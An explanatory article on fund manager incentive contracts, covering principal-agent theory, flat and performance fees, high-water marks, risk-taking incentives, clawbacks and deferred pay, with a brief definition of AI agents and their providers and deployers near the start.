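# Fund manager incentive contracts and why AI agents lack an equivalent

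## What a fund manager's contract is for

A fund manager invests other people's money under a contract that sets what the manager earns, often based on how the investments perform. The manager may receive a share of the profits, wait years for some of her pay or have to give it back, or be expected to keep some of her own savings in the fund. Economists treat such contracts as one case of a wider problem, how to get someone to act well on another person's behalf when that person cannot watch. Ross (1973) gave an early formal statement of the problem, and Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, found the same structure in medicine, farming, insurance and the running of large companies. The person who delegates the task, called the principal, sets a payment rule in advance. The other party then chooses what to do, and the principal sees a result that depends partly on that choice and partly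 on luck. Luck makes the problem hard because it prevents the principal from working back from the result to the action.

People now delegate tasks to software too. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal on someone's behalf with limited supervision. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a trip abroad. The system splits the goal into parts, compares destinations, plans an itinerary and books the flights and rooms. The provider is the firm that develops or sells the AI agent, as OpenAI did with Operator, a web-browsing AI agent it released in January 2025. The deployer is the firm or person that puts the AI agent to work, which may be a different party. If a travel company buys an AI agent from a provider and runs it for its customers, the company is the deployer and a customer who asks for a trip is a principal. Economists have long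 used "the agent" for anyone who acts for a principal, including fund managers, so we call the human fund manager "the manager" to avoid confusion.

### Investors, firms and portfolio managers

A fund pools the money of many investors, who gain or lose as the value of the pool changes. A management firm (American regulators call it the investment advisor) runs the fund and charges the investors a fee. A portfolio manager at the firm decides from day to day what to buy and sell. The best-documented case is the American mutual fund, which is open to the general public. *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (Ma, Tang and Gomez, 2018) cites industry figures showing that about half of US households held mutual funds and that the funds managed more than $16 trillion at the end of 2016.

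Money therefore reaches the manager through two contracts. Investors mostly pay the firm a percentage of the assets it manages, whatever the results. How the firm then pays its manager was largely unknown until 2005, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to require funds to describe it. Ma and colleagues collected these descriptions by hand for over 4,500 funds between 2006 and 2011. Nearly all the managers could earn a bonus on top of salary. In 79 percent of the funds, the bonus depended explicitly on investment performance, measured over three years on average, with periods ranging from one quarter to ten years. About half the funds linked the bonus to the management firm's profits, and only a fifth reported linking it to the fund's size. Almost 30 percent used deferred pay, which the firm awards but hands over only after a set period.

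Performance pay was more common where the firm belonged to a bank or broker, which might put its own business ahead of the fund's results, and less common where the manager had founded the firm or held a large stake in it. This pattern fits the idea that firms pay for performance when they have no better way to influence the manager. Ma and colleagues also found little difference in later returns between funds with and without performance pay, after controlling for firm, fund and manager characteristics. They interpret this as a sign that each firm chooses the contract that suits its situation. But the result would look much the same if the form of pay mattered little, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

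In many hedge funds, which are private funds for wealthy and institutional investors, the founder owns the management firm and also picks the investments, so there is one contract instead of two and the firm's fee is the manager's income. The table below follows a hypothetical fund of this kind that starts with $100 million and takes in no new money. It shows the fund's results before fees and, in the last column, what the manager would earn from a flat fee of 1 percent of year-end assets.

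| Year | Value at year end | Change over the year | Flat fee of 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 million | +20 percent | $1.20 million |
| 2 | $90 million | −25 percent | $0.90 million |
| 3 | $108 million | +20 percent | $1.08 million |
| 4 | $135 million | +25 percent | $1.35 million |

In year 2 the investors lose $30 million. The manager still collects $900,000, only $300,000 less than the year before.

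### What the investor cannot see

Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe, such as effort or the amount of risk taken. Its older name, moral hazard, comes from insurance, where a person with fire cover has less reason to be careful with matches. The fund industry's example is the "closet indexer", who charges for active research while holding roughly what a cheap fund that copies the market would hold. Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter (2009), in *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, model the effort behind such research. In their model, the manager works to obtain a signal about future prices. More work makes the signal more likely to be informative rather than noise, but she cannot tell which she has received. The investor cannot see the work and, in the hardest version of the model, cannot see the signal either. When the example fund rises 20 percent in its first year,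 the gain may come from research or from a rise in the whole market.

A manager chooses how much risk the portfolio takes as well as how hard to work. *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (Palomino and Prat, 2003) centers on the choice of risk. A fund that holds sound companies and a fund that borrows heavily to hold weak ones may report the same 20 percent gain to their clients.

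Hidden type is a quality that the principal cannot observe before hiring. In insurance the problem is called adverse selection, since the people most eager to buy cover are often those most likely to claim. In a fund the hidden quality is skill. Two managers might apply for the investor's money with the same four-year record, the one in the table, when one can pick investments and the other has been lucky. The yearly returns average 10 percent, but they vary so widely that the standard error of that average (a measure of how far chance alone could plausibly have moved it) is nearly 12 percentage points. A manager with no skill could plausibly have produced this record. If the true average were 10 percent and returns kept varying this much, it would take about 22 years of results for the average to be two standard errors above zero. Zero is also a low bar, because the investor could have had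 the market's return from a cheap index fund.

The same arithmetic limits how much a long relationship can help with hidden action. Arrow describes a result by the economist Roy Radner: if the relationship lasts long enough, the principal can keep a running total of the results and impose a severe penalty whenever it drops below a certain line. If the line is in the right place, a persistent shirker is sure to cross it eventually and a diligent worker hardly ever does. But the shirker may take too long to cross it to help an investor who has to decide this year whether to leave $100 million where it is.

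The flat fee gives the manager a stake in the fund's performance, since she receives 1 percent of any gain in its value. But if a piece of research would cost her $200,000 and add $2 million to the fund, it would earn her only $20,000 in fees, even though it is worth doing for her and the investors taken together. On that year's fee alone she would skip it, and the investors would never know she had passed it up. The incentive is stronger if good results attract clients and poor results drive them away, because her fee then also rises or falls as clients come and go. Ma and colleagues found some evidence that this pressure from clients substitutes for explicit performance pay. However, the clients are responding to published results, which are the same noisy numbers as before.

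The flat fee is even less useful as a test of skill, because a skilled manager and a lucky one would both accept 1 percent. Insurers face a similar problem and respond by offering a menu of policies. Customers who agree to bear more of the first losses get cheaper cover, which attracts those at low risk. An investor could similarly offer a small fixed fee with a large share of profits, hoping that only a manager who can produce profits would accept. This assumes that managers know how good they are. Dybvig and colleagues doubt that they do, and suspect that the managers who are most optimistic about their own performance are naive and perhaps not good managers. If they are right, this kind of menu sorts managers by confidence, which an investor has no particular reason to pay for.

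### Why the manager does not simply take all the risk

On paper the hidden-action problem has an easy solution. Arrow writes the result as x and the manager's fee as a function of it, s(x). The manager chooses the action a that gives her the highest expected value of V[s(x)] − W(a), where V is what the money is worth to her and W(a) is what the action costs her in effort. Now let the investor take a fixed amount c and leave her everything else:

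s(x) = x − c

She then keeps every extra dollar the fund earns and bears every dollar it loses. She will do the $200,000 of research because she keeps the $2 million it produces, and she will avoid a bad gamble because she would bear the losses. The investor does not need to see what she does. The only limit on c is that it must leave her at least as well off as she would be in another job (the "participation constraint"). A landlord who lets a farm for a fixed rent has made the same kind of contract. If the manager is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about the average outcome and not the spread around it, no other arrangement does better.

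It fails because the manager's wealth is limited. Suppose that at the start of year 2, with the fund at $120 million, she promises the investors $126 million by the end of the year and agrees to make up any shortfall. The fund ends the year at $90 million, so she owes $36 million. If she owns $2 million, the investors recover that and bear the other $34 million. This is an example of limited liability, a cap on what a party can be made to lose, whether it comes from the law, the contract or the party's lack of money. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it has too little to pay the damages a court could order. *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, a textbook treatment, lists a firm's ability to shift all risk onto its manager among the often unrealistic assumptions behind the standard result.

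Besides leaving the investors short, the floor changes what the manager wants to do. Suppose that, under the same promise of $126 million, she can choose between a safe plan that brings the fund to $130 million for certain and a gamble that takes it to $160 million or $80 million with equal chances. The gamble is worse by $10 million on average. A manager who could pay any loss in full would compare a sure gain of $4 million with an even chance of gaining $34 million or losing $46 million, an average loss of $6 million, and choose the safe plan. But a manager who has only $2 million can lose no more than that, so the gamble is worth $16 million to her on average, four times as much as the safe plan. The investors bear the rest of the loss if it fails. DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi, in *Risking Other People's Money*, see this mechanism in the losses of 2008. In their account, managers could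 collect bonuses on short-term gains from positions that carried a small chance of disaster, and limited liability left them too little exposed to the disaster.

The contract would still be a problem if the manager were wealthy, because people dislike large risks even when they can afford them. Suppose a manager owns $10 million and faces an even chance of winning or losing $8 million. With logarithmic utility, which Dybvig and colleagues mostly assume for both parties, she would value her position the same as a certain $6 million. She would therefore give up as much as $4 million to avoid a bet that loses nothing on average. The same swing matters far less to an investor who spreads savings over many funds. Making the manager bear all the risk is therefore expensive, because the investor has to pay her to bear a risk that the investor could bear more cheaply. Arrow places the limit where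 the risks become large compared with the wealth of the person bearing them, and remarks that nobody can hold the president of a large corporation responsible for all the ups and downs of its income.

The contract is a compromise in which the manager bears some of the result and the investor bears the rest. Sharecropping is a much older example. A tenant too poor to risk owing a fixed rent after a bad harvest gives the landlord a share of the crop instead. This weakens the tenant's incentive to work but does not remove it.

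Theory is less help with the exact terms of the compromise, which vary with a model's assumptions. In the model of Dybvig and colleagues, the investor and manager would split the fund in fixed proportions if the investor could see the manager's effort. When the investor can see the manager's signal but not the effort, the best fee adds a share of the amount by which the fund beats a passive benchmark. In Palomino and Prat's model, where the manager controls risk, the best contract pays a fixed bonus for any return above a threshold. Even that contract can lead to too much risk or too little, depending on how much return the manager sacrifices by straying from the efficient level. Arrow had already noticed that the theory explains very well why crop-sharing exists but is a poor guide to the shares, which custom keeps much the same from farm to farm. There is little reason to expect it to explain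 a performance fee of 20 percent any better.

Incentive pay does not work without limits on what the manager may do with the portfolio, and this is one result from these models that does carry over to practice. If a fee exposes the manager to twice the risk she wants, she can cancel the incentive by moving half of the fund into cash. Dybvig and colleagues conclude that restrictions on trading are an essential part of the contract. Actual investment guidelines contain many such restrictions, including lists of permitted assets, maximum holdings in one company or industry, and limits on derivatives, though the model would not predict all of them.

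### Two questions for every term

A reader can assess each term of a manager's contract by what it puts at risk and what the manager must want, own or expect for that risk to matter. The fixed promise of $126 million puts everything she has at risk. For the promise to bind her in year 2, she must own $36 million that the investors can reach and be willing to stake it. Under the flat fee, her pay drops by 1 percent of any fall in the fund, and she may lose later years' fees if clients leave. This requires no wealth, but she must want the money more than the time she would save by doing less, and she must expect to still be in business when the later fees come due.

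The models usually assume that the manager wants money, which Arrow thought too narrow. He observed that professionals are guided in good part by ethics they learn in training, and that formal punishments and, more broadly, reputation help enforce those ethics. *Delegated Portfolio Management* (Stracca, 2006) surveys reputation as a feature of fund management relationships that last more than one period. Reputation can constrain only a manager who expects to need a good one later. A performance fee requires less, because the manager risks only income she hopes to earn, not anything she already owns. A manager without a fortune can therefore sign such a contract, but a bad year also costs her much less than it costs her clients.

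## Performance fees and high-water marks

A performance fee gives the manager a share of the fund's profit, most often 20 percent, and costs her nothing when the fund makes a loss. If the fund is worth S₀ at the start of the year and S₁ at the end, then

fee = 0.20 × max(S₁ − S₀, 0)

where "max" picks the larger of the two numbers in the brackets, so that a loss gives a fee of zero instead of a negative fee. Hedge funds usually charge this on top of a flat fee of 1 or 2 percent of assets.

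The manager earns much more for extra effort under this formula than under the flat fee. The $200,000 piece of research that was not worth her while at 1 percent now earns her a fifth of the $2 million it adds, or $400,000. She therefore does it, provided that the fund is in profit for the year. If the fund is heading for a loss, the extra $2 million only reduces the loss and earns her no performance fee.

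It is harder to show that the fee leads to better results. In *Hedge Fund Fee Structure and Risk Exposure*, Braun and Roche (2017) review the evidence and cite a 1999 study of more than 900 hedge funds, in which Ackermann, McEnally and Ravenscraft found that the fee helped to explain risk-adjusted returns. Better managers may charge more, in which case the fee would reflect their skill and not cause their results. But Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross (1998) found in *High Water Marks* that past performance did not explain which funds charged higher performance fees.

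In finance terms, the fee is a call option, the right to buy something at a price fixed in advance. Someone with a call on the whole fund at $100 million would gain $20 million by using it if the fund ended the year at $120 million, and would let it lapse if the fund ended at $90 million. The manager holds one-fifth of such an option, and each January she gets a new one with the price set at the fund's current value. Options generally gain value as the underlying asset becomes more volatile, because the holder shares in large gains but not in large losses.

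### Carrying losses forward

A new option every year is generous to the manager. In the four-year example, she collects fees in years 3 and 4 partly for recovering the $30 million she lost in year 2.

A high-water mark prevents this. It is the highest past value of the investor's holding, and the manager earns a performance fee only on value above it. In the formula, the mark H takes the place of S₀:

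fee = 0.20 × max(S₁ − H, 0)

The table compares the two versions, in millions of dollars. It ignores the flat fee and the effect of fees on the fund's value.

| Year | Value at year end | Fee without a mark | Mark at start of year | Fee with a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 4.0 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 3 | 108 | 3.6 | 120 | 0 |
| 4 | 135 | 5.4 | 120 | 3.0 |
| Total | | 13.0 | | 7.0 |

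The fund gained $35 million over the four years. With the high-water mark, investors pay $7.0 million in performance fees, which is exactly 20 percent of that gain, compared with 37 percent without the mark.

Each investor has a separate mark, based on when they invested. Someone who put in $9 million at the fund's low point, at the end of year 2, would have a mark of $9 million. By the end of year 4 that holding would have grown to $13.5 million, and the investor would pay a fee of $900,000 on the whole $4.5 million gain, while the original investors paid only on the part above $120 million.

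George Soros's Quantum Fund charged 1 percent of assets and 20 percent of profits above its high-water mark. In 1995 it returned 49 percent before fees on $3.7 billion, and Goetzmann and colleagues estimate that the manager earned $393 million. The next year the fund lost 1.5 percent, and the manager earned only the flat fee, $54 million.

Aragon and Qian (2006), in *The Role of High-water Marks in Hedge Fund Compensation*, explain that managers offer a mark, even though it nearly halves the manager's fees in the example, because investors cannot see skill directly. In their model, good and bad managers can offer the same contract terms, but a good manager is more likely to have a profitable year. The mark only matters when a loss comes before a gain. Suppose a good manager makes a profit in eight years out of ten and a weaker one in six out of ten. The chance of a loss followed by a gain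 is then 16 percent for the good manager and 24 percent for the weaker one, so the mark costs the weaker manager more. This deters some weak managers from entering the business. Aragon and Qian show that if investors could see skill directly, offering a mark would not be the best choice for any manager.

Their data on 5,699 hedge funds from 1994 to 2005 fit this account fairly well. Management firms with shorter track records, which have more to prove, used marks more often. Funds that made investors commit their money for a year (a "lockup") used them 15 to 22 percent more often. Lockups stop investors from leaving a bad manager, so the mark matters more. However, the share of new funds with a mark rose from 49 percent in 1994 to 94 percent in 2005. When nearly every new fund has a mark, an investor learns little from seeing one in a contract, although it may still keep some weak managers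 out. The explanation also assumes that managers know how good they are, which Dybvig and colleagues doubted. A mark does not stop an unskilled manager from producing a good record for a while by taking rare, large risks.

### What the contract costs investors

Goetzmann and colleagues used option-pricing methods to value all of a manager's future fees. If the manager charges only a flat fee of 1.5 percent of the holding each year and the investor withdraws 5 percent, the manager receives $1.50 of every $6.50 that leaves the account. The present value of the flat fee is therefore 23 percent of the initial investment.

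For the performance fee, they derive a formula. In the simplest case, where the investor never pulls out because of losses, the value of all future performance fees is

P = [kH / (γ(1 + k) − 1)] × (S/H)^γ

Here k is the fee rate, S the current value of the holding and H its mark. The exponent γ is a number above 1 that depends on volatility, interest rates, fees and withdrawals. The first factor is the value of the fees when the fund is at its mark. The second reduces that value when the fund is below its mark, because the manager has to wait for it to return there.

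With a 20 percent performance fee, volatility of 15 percent a year and the withdrawals above, γ is about 2.1 and the performance fee is worth 13.1 percent of the investment. The flat fee is then worth 20.1 percent, slightly less than before because the performance fee reduces the fund on which the flat fee is charged. Together, the two fees are worth about a third of the investment. This share is sensitive to the assumptions. The paper gives a representative total of 10 to 20 percent in its introduction, but its conclusion gives that range for the performance fee alone and 30 to 40 percent for the total.

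A good manager can be worth her fee. Goetzmann and colleagues calculate that, for a fund with 15 percent volatility, she would have to beat a fair return for the fund's risk by 3 to 4 percentage points a year to justify a performance fee of 15 to 20 percent. At 25 percent volatility, a 20 percent fee requires 3.5 to 7.5 points. They thought many hedge funds had outperformed by this much in the early 1990s.

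A high-water mark can also keep investors with a manager they would otherwise leave. Goetzmann and colleagues give the example of an investor with $70 million in a fund whose mark is $100 million. The next $30 million of gains will be free of performance fees, which makes the investment worth $70.4 million. Moving to a slightly better manager would set a new mark at $70 million, and the investment would be worth only $70.1 million. It would be worth $73.3 million with the new manager if the investor could keep the old mark.

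### The incentive to gamble

Suppose the example fund stands at $90 million with a high-water mark of $120 million, and the manager finds a fair bet that would leave it at $135 million or $45 million with equal chances. The average is $90 million, so the bet has no expected gain for the investors before fees. The manager earns $3 million if it succeeds, which is 20 percent of the $15 million above the mark, and no performance fee if it fails. Her expected fee is $1.5 million, and it comes out of the investors' money. If she leaves the fund where it is, she earns no performance fee that year.

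A risk-averse manager may not respond this way, because option-like pay already swings far more than the fund does. If the fund is at $135 million shortly before the year ends, she expects a fee of $3.0 million. A 5 percent fall, to $128.25 million, would cut her fee to $1.65 million, a drop of 45 percent. *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter, 2000) models a risk-averse manager whose pay is a call option on the assets she controls. She sometimes chooses less volatility than she would with her own money, and giving her more options makes her more cautious. Ross (2004) similarly concluded that option-like pay does not necessarily make people seek more risk.

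This is reassuring about a manager well above her high-water mark, but much less so about one far below it. In Carpenter's solution, the manager ends up either far above the option's threshold or far below it, and her chosen volatility goes to infinity as the value of the assets approaches zero. Stock options give company executives a similar incentive, and *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* cites several studies in which more option pay went with more volatile share prices.

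The manager's other reason for restraint is that she expects to earn fees in later years. Under the assumptions used above, the formula of Goetzmann and colleagues values all her later fees, flat and performance together, at about $27 million with the fund at $90 million. They would be worth about $45 million if the bet succeeded, and nothing if it failed and the investors left. The bet is then worth $1.5 million plus half of $45 million, or about $24 million. This is less than $27 million, so she should turn it down. But if the investors would stay after the loss, the later fees would still be worth about $12 million. That raises the value of the bet to about $30 million, and she should take it.

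In this calculation, the investors' readiness to leave restrains her. Goetzmann and colleagues find the same when they let the manager choose her volatility. If investors never leave because of losses, she maximizes her fees by taking as much risk as she can. If they leave when the fund falls to half its high-water mark, a manager who normally runs 15 percent volatility should cut it to 8.6 percent once the fund drops below three-quarters of the mark.

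Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-water marks*, show that a long horizon can restrain a manager even without that threat. In their model, a manager who is indifferent to risk and whose contract has no fixed end still keeps a constant fraction of the fund in risky assets and the rest in safe ones, as a fairly bold risk-averse investor would. A large gain earns her a fee but also raises the mark the fund must exceed before she earns another, and a large loss delays all later fees. With a fixed end date, the restraint disappears. Braun and Roche, who extend the model, note that volatility then grows without limit as the end approaches.

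The restraint also requires that risky investments earn more on average than safe ones. Otherwise, Braun and Roche point out, there is again no limit to the risk the manager wants. Her future fees are worth protecting only if she has a profitable way to make the fund grow. The bet that turns $90 million into either $135 million or $45 million is fair, so its expected profit is zero, and a long horizon alone would not restrain a manager with nothing better to offer.

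In Drechsler's model (*Risk Choice under High-Water Marks*, 2014), a manager reduces risk after losses if she has poor prospects elsewhere, if investors are quick to dismiss her, or if the flat fee is high. Otherwise she gambles. The option to walk away increases the risk she takes, even in many cases where she would never use it. In Braun and Roche's model, by contrast, the flat fee leads her to take more risk because it insures part of her income.

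The evidence is also mixed. Braun and Roche examined monthly returns from 1976 to 2013 and found that when funds were 20 percent below their mark, their volatility over the next twelve months was 1.9 percentage points higher, an increase of about 16 percent. Funds in serious danger of closing took less risk, as the models with a threat of dismissal predict. Other research found no extra risk-taking below the mark, or found that funds far below it reduced their volatility. Aragon and Nanda (2012) found that poor performers tended to increase risk unless they had a high-water mark. The mark may therefore restrain risk-taking more than the fair bet suggests, at least among managers who plan to stay.

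How soon the fee falls due probably matters more than its shape. In *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers*, Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino (2026) found that mutual funds with performance fees had stronger short-term incentives than other funds, and similar or weaker long-term ones. Jonathan Cornish, an investment manager who spent six years choosing funds for clients, recalls that several stock pickers who were behind their benchmark in December 2021 started buying cryptocurrencies. This is only an anecdote, but one would expect such behavior from people whose option was about to expire.

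### Closing a fund below its mark

With the fund at $90 million and its high-water mark at $120 million, the manager faces a long period of earning only the flat fee. Under Goetzmann and colleagues' formula, her future performance fees are worth $8.6 million, down from $15.7 million when the fund was at its mark. If she could close the fund and open a new one with the same $90 million, those fees would be worth $11.8 million, because the new mark would be $90 million. Goetzmann and colleagues remark that managers would obviously prefer this if they could find investors willing to fund them.

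Many hedge funds close after falling below their high-water mark. *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2020), the largest study of the fees, covers nearly 6,000 hedge funds from 1995 to 2016. Each quarter, about 3 percent or less of the funds above their mark closed or otherwise left the data, compared with 6 percent of funds that were 5 percent below it and 7 to 9 percent of those at least 10 percent below. Funds in this last group also lost about 4 percent of their assets a quarter to net withdrawals.

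When either side ends the relationship, the investors lose the right to recover their losses free of performance fees. Suppose the example fund closes at the end of year 2 and the investors put their $90 million into another fund, which then has the same results. Their new mark is $90 million, so they pay 20 percent of the rise to $135 million, or $9.0 million. With the $4.0 million they paid in year 1, their fees total $13.0 million, the same as they would have paid without a high-water mark.

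Ben-David and colleagues call the lost right a "fee credit" and estimate that investors forfeited $24.2 billion of these credits when funds closed and another $25.6 billion when they withdrew their money. The total equals 44 percent of all the performance fees investors paid. The researchers acknowledge that many of the closed funds would have gone on producing mediocre returns, so investors could never have used all of the credits. Withdrawing did not help investors much either, because funds did slightly better after money flowed out than after money flowed in.

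Closure also weakens the high-water mark as a screen for skill. In Aragon and Qian's model, a fund that loses its investors after a bad year cannot find new ones and has to shut down for good. According to Cornish, some managers close and then reopen under a new firm name a few years later. A weak manager who expects to have that option has less reason to stay out of the business.

### Fees over two decades

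The hedge funds in the study by Ben-David and colleagues charged an average of 19.0 percent of profits, but over the 22 years studied, their investors paid 49.6 percent of total profits. After flat fees, the funds earned $228.2 billion above a short-term interest rate, and the managers took $113.3 billion of it in performance fees. Counting flat fees as well, investors kept 36 cents of each dollar their money earned above that rate.

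About half of the gap between 19.0 and 49.6 percent arises because losses in one fund don't reduce the fees owed to another, even when no investor withdraws and no fund closes. An investor who makes $30 million in one fund and loses $20 million in another has gained $10 million, but owes the first manager $6 million and gets nothing from the second. The effective rate is 60 percent, even though each contract sets it at 20. Investors paid $4.4 billion in performance fees for 2008, when the funds together lost $147.1 billion before fees, because about a fifth of the money was in holdings that still made a profit above their marks. These unoffset losses raised the effective rate from 19 to 34.5 percent. Withdrawals after losses added 8.4 points and fund closures 5.4, and most of the remainder came from funds that were still below their marks when the data ended.

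The 49.6 percent is an aggregate across funds, not a rate that any single manager charged. Investors paid about 21 percent on holdings that made money in a given year and owed a fee. The aggregate ratio also depends heavily on the end date. By the end of 2008, the funds had made a small cumulative loss since 1995 while their managers had collected nearly $52 billion in performance fees, so the ratio had no meaningful value. Ben-David and colleagues estimated the fees from reported returns because funds do not publish them.

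Comparing individual funds casts more doubt on the idea of pay for performance. In a 2021 revision of the paper, Ben-David and colleagues report that funds with negative lifetime returns in dollars still earned performance fees of about 0.8 percent of assets a year. Their managers had collected the fees in good years and kept them when later losses wiped out the gains. Funds with profits of around 4 percent a year took about half the profits in performance fees, while funds with profits above 8 percent took about a quarter.

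Annual payment is a large part of the reason. Cornish describes a fund with around $10 billion that gained about 50 percent in 2020, took roughly $1 billion in performance fees on December 31, and had lost 53 percent by the end of January. Private equity funds also charge 20 percent, but they buy whole companies and generally don't take a share of the profit until they sell them. In the same revision, Ben-David and colleagues estimate the effective rate for private equity funds at about 22 percent.

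### Fees that fall as well as rise

Under a symmetric fee, the manager receives 20 percent of any profit and pays 20 percent of any loss. In the example, she receives $4.0 million in year 1, pays $6.0 million in year 2, and receives $3.6 million and $5.4 million in the last two years. Her net fee is $7.0 million, the same as with a high-water mark.

If the fund closes after year 2, the manager keeps her $4.0 million year 1 fee under the high-water mark. Under the symmetric fee, she has by then paid back that fee and another $2.0 million, which is 20 percent of the $10 million her investors have lost. The symmetric fee also removes the appeal of the fair bet, since she would gain or lose $9.0 million with equal chances. Ben-David and colleagues calculate that investors would have paid $69.8 billion less if all the hedge funds in their sample had charged symmetric fees.

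Since Congress amended the Investment Advisers Act in 1970, a firm that manages a US mutual fund may charge investors a performance fee only if the fee goes down for results below a suitable index by as much as it goes up for results above it. This is called a fulcrum fee. The rule doesn't apply to hedge funds that accept only wealthy or institutional clients, or to what the firm pays its own portfolio manager, who can still receive a bonus that never falls below zero. Few mutual funds use fulcrum fees. Aragon and Qian cite a 2003 count by Elton, Gruber and Blake in which fewer than 2 percent of stock and bond funds charged performance fees.

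A fully symmetric fee works only if the manager can pay her share of the losses. In year 2 the fund lost $30 million, so she owes a fifth of that, or $6.0 million. Her flat fee covers $900,000, and the other $5.1 million has to come from her savings. A fund can avoid this by making the adjustment small enough that the flat fee always covers it, but then the incentive is small too.

A one-sided fee with a high-water mark doesn't require the manager to have savings. After year 2 she must win back $30 million before she can earn another performance fee, but this constrains her only while she wants the fees above the mark and expects to stay long enough to collect them. If she retires or raises a new fund elsewhere, she gives up only those future fees.

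## Deferred pay and clawbacks

Under a high-water mark, the manager in the four-year example keeps her $4.0 million fee for year 1 even if the fund closes at $90 million a year later. Deferral, malus, clawback and escrow are ways to withhold or recover that fee. The simplest way to tell them apart is by who holds the money when the loss appears.

Under deferral, the payer holds the manager's pay until a later date. That pay depends on later results only if the contract also has a malus clause, which lets the payer cancel deferred pay before handing it over. Under a clawback, the manager has already received the pay and must return it. Under escrow, a third party such as a bank holds the pay and releases it to either side as the contract directs.

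Suppose the contract limits the manager's total performance fee to 20 percent of the fund's profit over its whole life. A fund that opens at $100 million and closes at $90 million has made no profit, so she should end up with no performance fee.

| Terms for the $4.0 million fee | Who holds it at the end of year 2 | What the investors get back |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in full, no clawback | Manager | Nothing |
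| Paid in full, with a clawback | Manager | $4.0 million, if she still has it |
| Half deferred, with malus | Manager $2.0 million, fund $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Half in escrow | Manager $2.0 million, bank $2.0 million | $2.0 million |

The clawback entitles the investors to more money than malus does. But if the manager has spent $3 million of the fee and owns nothing else, the clawback returns $1.0 million, while malus still saves the investors $2.0 million because it cancels pay the manager has not yet received.

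Under malus, the party holding the deferred pay gains by finding fault with the manager. Escrow removes that temptation and also protects the manager if the payer goes bankrupt. When a management firm employs the portfolio manager, the firm normally keeps any deferred bonus it cancels, so the money does not go to the investors who bore the loss.

A clawback also changes which gambles appeal to the manager. At the end of year 1, with the fund at $120 million, she might have the chance to make a fair bet that would take it to either $140 million or $100 million. With only a high-water mark, the bet is worth $2.0 million to her on average, since she earns another $4.0 million if it succeeds and loses nothing if it fails. With a full clawback, it is worth nothing on average, because she would have to return $4.0 million if it failed.

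Once the fund has fallen to $90 million, the effect reverses. The earlier bet would take the fund to either $135 million or $45 million. If it succeeds, she keeps the $4.0 million and earns another $3.0 million. If it fails, she repays the $4.0 million she would have had to repay anyway. The bet is worth $3.5 million to her on average, compared with $1.5 million under the high-water mark alone. So a clawback restrains a manager whose investors are ahead, but it can make risky bets more attractive when they are behind and the final settlement is still to come.

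### Clawbacks in private equity

Clawbacks are a standard term in private equity, where profits arrive one company at a time. A fund might raise $100 million and spend $50 million on each of two companies. In year 3 it sells the first for $90 million, a profit of $40 million. If the contract pays the manager deal by deal, she and her partners then receive 20 percent of that profit, or $8 million, as "carried interest". In year 8 the fund sells the second company for $10 million, a loss of $40 million.

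The fund has returned exactly what it raised. When it winds up, the investors compare the carried interest already paid with 20 percent of the total profit, which is zero. By that calculation, the partners owe back all $8.0 million.

The contract usually limits the repayment to what the managers kept after tax, because they may be unable to recover tax they paid years earlier on a profit that later disappeared. At a tax rate of 25 percent, they kept $6.0 million, so the investors bear the other $2.0 million.

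The investors then have to collect the $6.0 million. The legal recipient of carried interest is typically a partnership that was set up for the one fund and has long since passed the money on to its members. Because the partnership owns little, investors ask the individual partners for guarantees. Suppose four partners each kept $1.5 million. If each guarantees only her own share and one is bankrupt, the investors recover $4.5 million. A joint guarantee would make the other three cover the missing $1.5 million. Partners tend to resist this because each would be liable for money a colleague had spent.

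Escrow makes the investors less dependent on the guarantees. If the contract requires 30 percent of the carried interest to go into escrow, a bank has held $2.4 million since year 3. The partners then owe the remaining $3.6 million, or $900,000 each, so one partner's bankruptcy costs the investors $900,000 instead of $1.5 million.

A fund can avoid most of this by repaying the investors' capital before it pays any carried interest. The $90 million from the first sale then goes to the investors, and the $10 million from the second repays the rest of their $100 million. The partners receive no carried interest, so there is none to recover. But if the second company had succeeded, the partners would have waited until year 8 for money that a deal-by-deal contract would have paid them in year 3.

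### How long to wait

Deferring a manager's pay gives the investor more time to gather evidence about what she did, but a manager who would rather have her money now will ask for more if she has to wait. *Only Time Will Tell* (Inderst and Opp, 2019) works out how long to defer pay given this trade-off. In its model, the manager acts once, at the start, and the investor cannot see whether she took care. Signals then arrive over time, such as whether a loan has defaulted. The manager has limited liability, so the worst the investor can do is pay no bonus.

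If both sides care only about averages, the best contract pays only when the results up to the payment date are the ones that point most strongly to care. Inderst and Opp measure the strength of that evidence by a number I(t) between 0 and 1, where t is the length of the wait. It never falls as t grows, because the investor could always ignore the later signals. When the only signal is whether the fund has survived, it is

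I(t) = 1 − (chance that a careless manager's fund survives to t) / (chance that a careful manager's fund survives to t)

Suppose funds collapse at a rate of 5 percent a year under careful managers and 25 percent a year under careless ones. After one year, 95 percent of the careful managers' funds and 78 percent of the careless managers' funds survive, so I(t) is only 0.18. A bonus for surviving one year would mostly reward managers whose funds would have survived without any care. After five and a half years, the survival rates are 76 and 25 percent, and I(t) is 0.67.

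If taking care costs the manager an amount k, the bonus has to be worth at least k / I(t) to her, or she would do better to be careless. The investor pays more than this, because of the delay. If the manager discounts future pay at a rate 10 percentage points a year higher than the investor does, the investor's expected cost in present value is

cost = k × e^(0.10t) / I(t)

With k at $200,000, the investor's cost is as follows.

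| Length of the wait | What the bonus must be worth to the manager | What it costs the investor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.10 million | $1.22 million |
| 5.5 years | $0.30 million | $0.52 million |
| 10 years | $0.23 million | $0.63 million |

Deferring pay for five and a half years costs the least. By then the evidence is growing by only 10 percent a year, which no longer makes up for the manager's impatience. If the gap between the two discount rates were 20 points instead of 10, the cheapest deferral would be about three and a half years.

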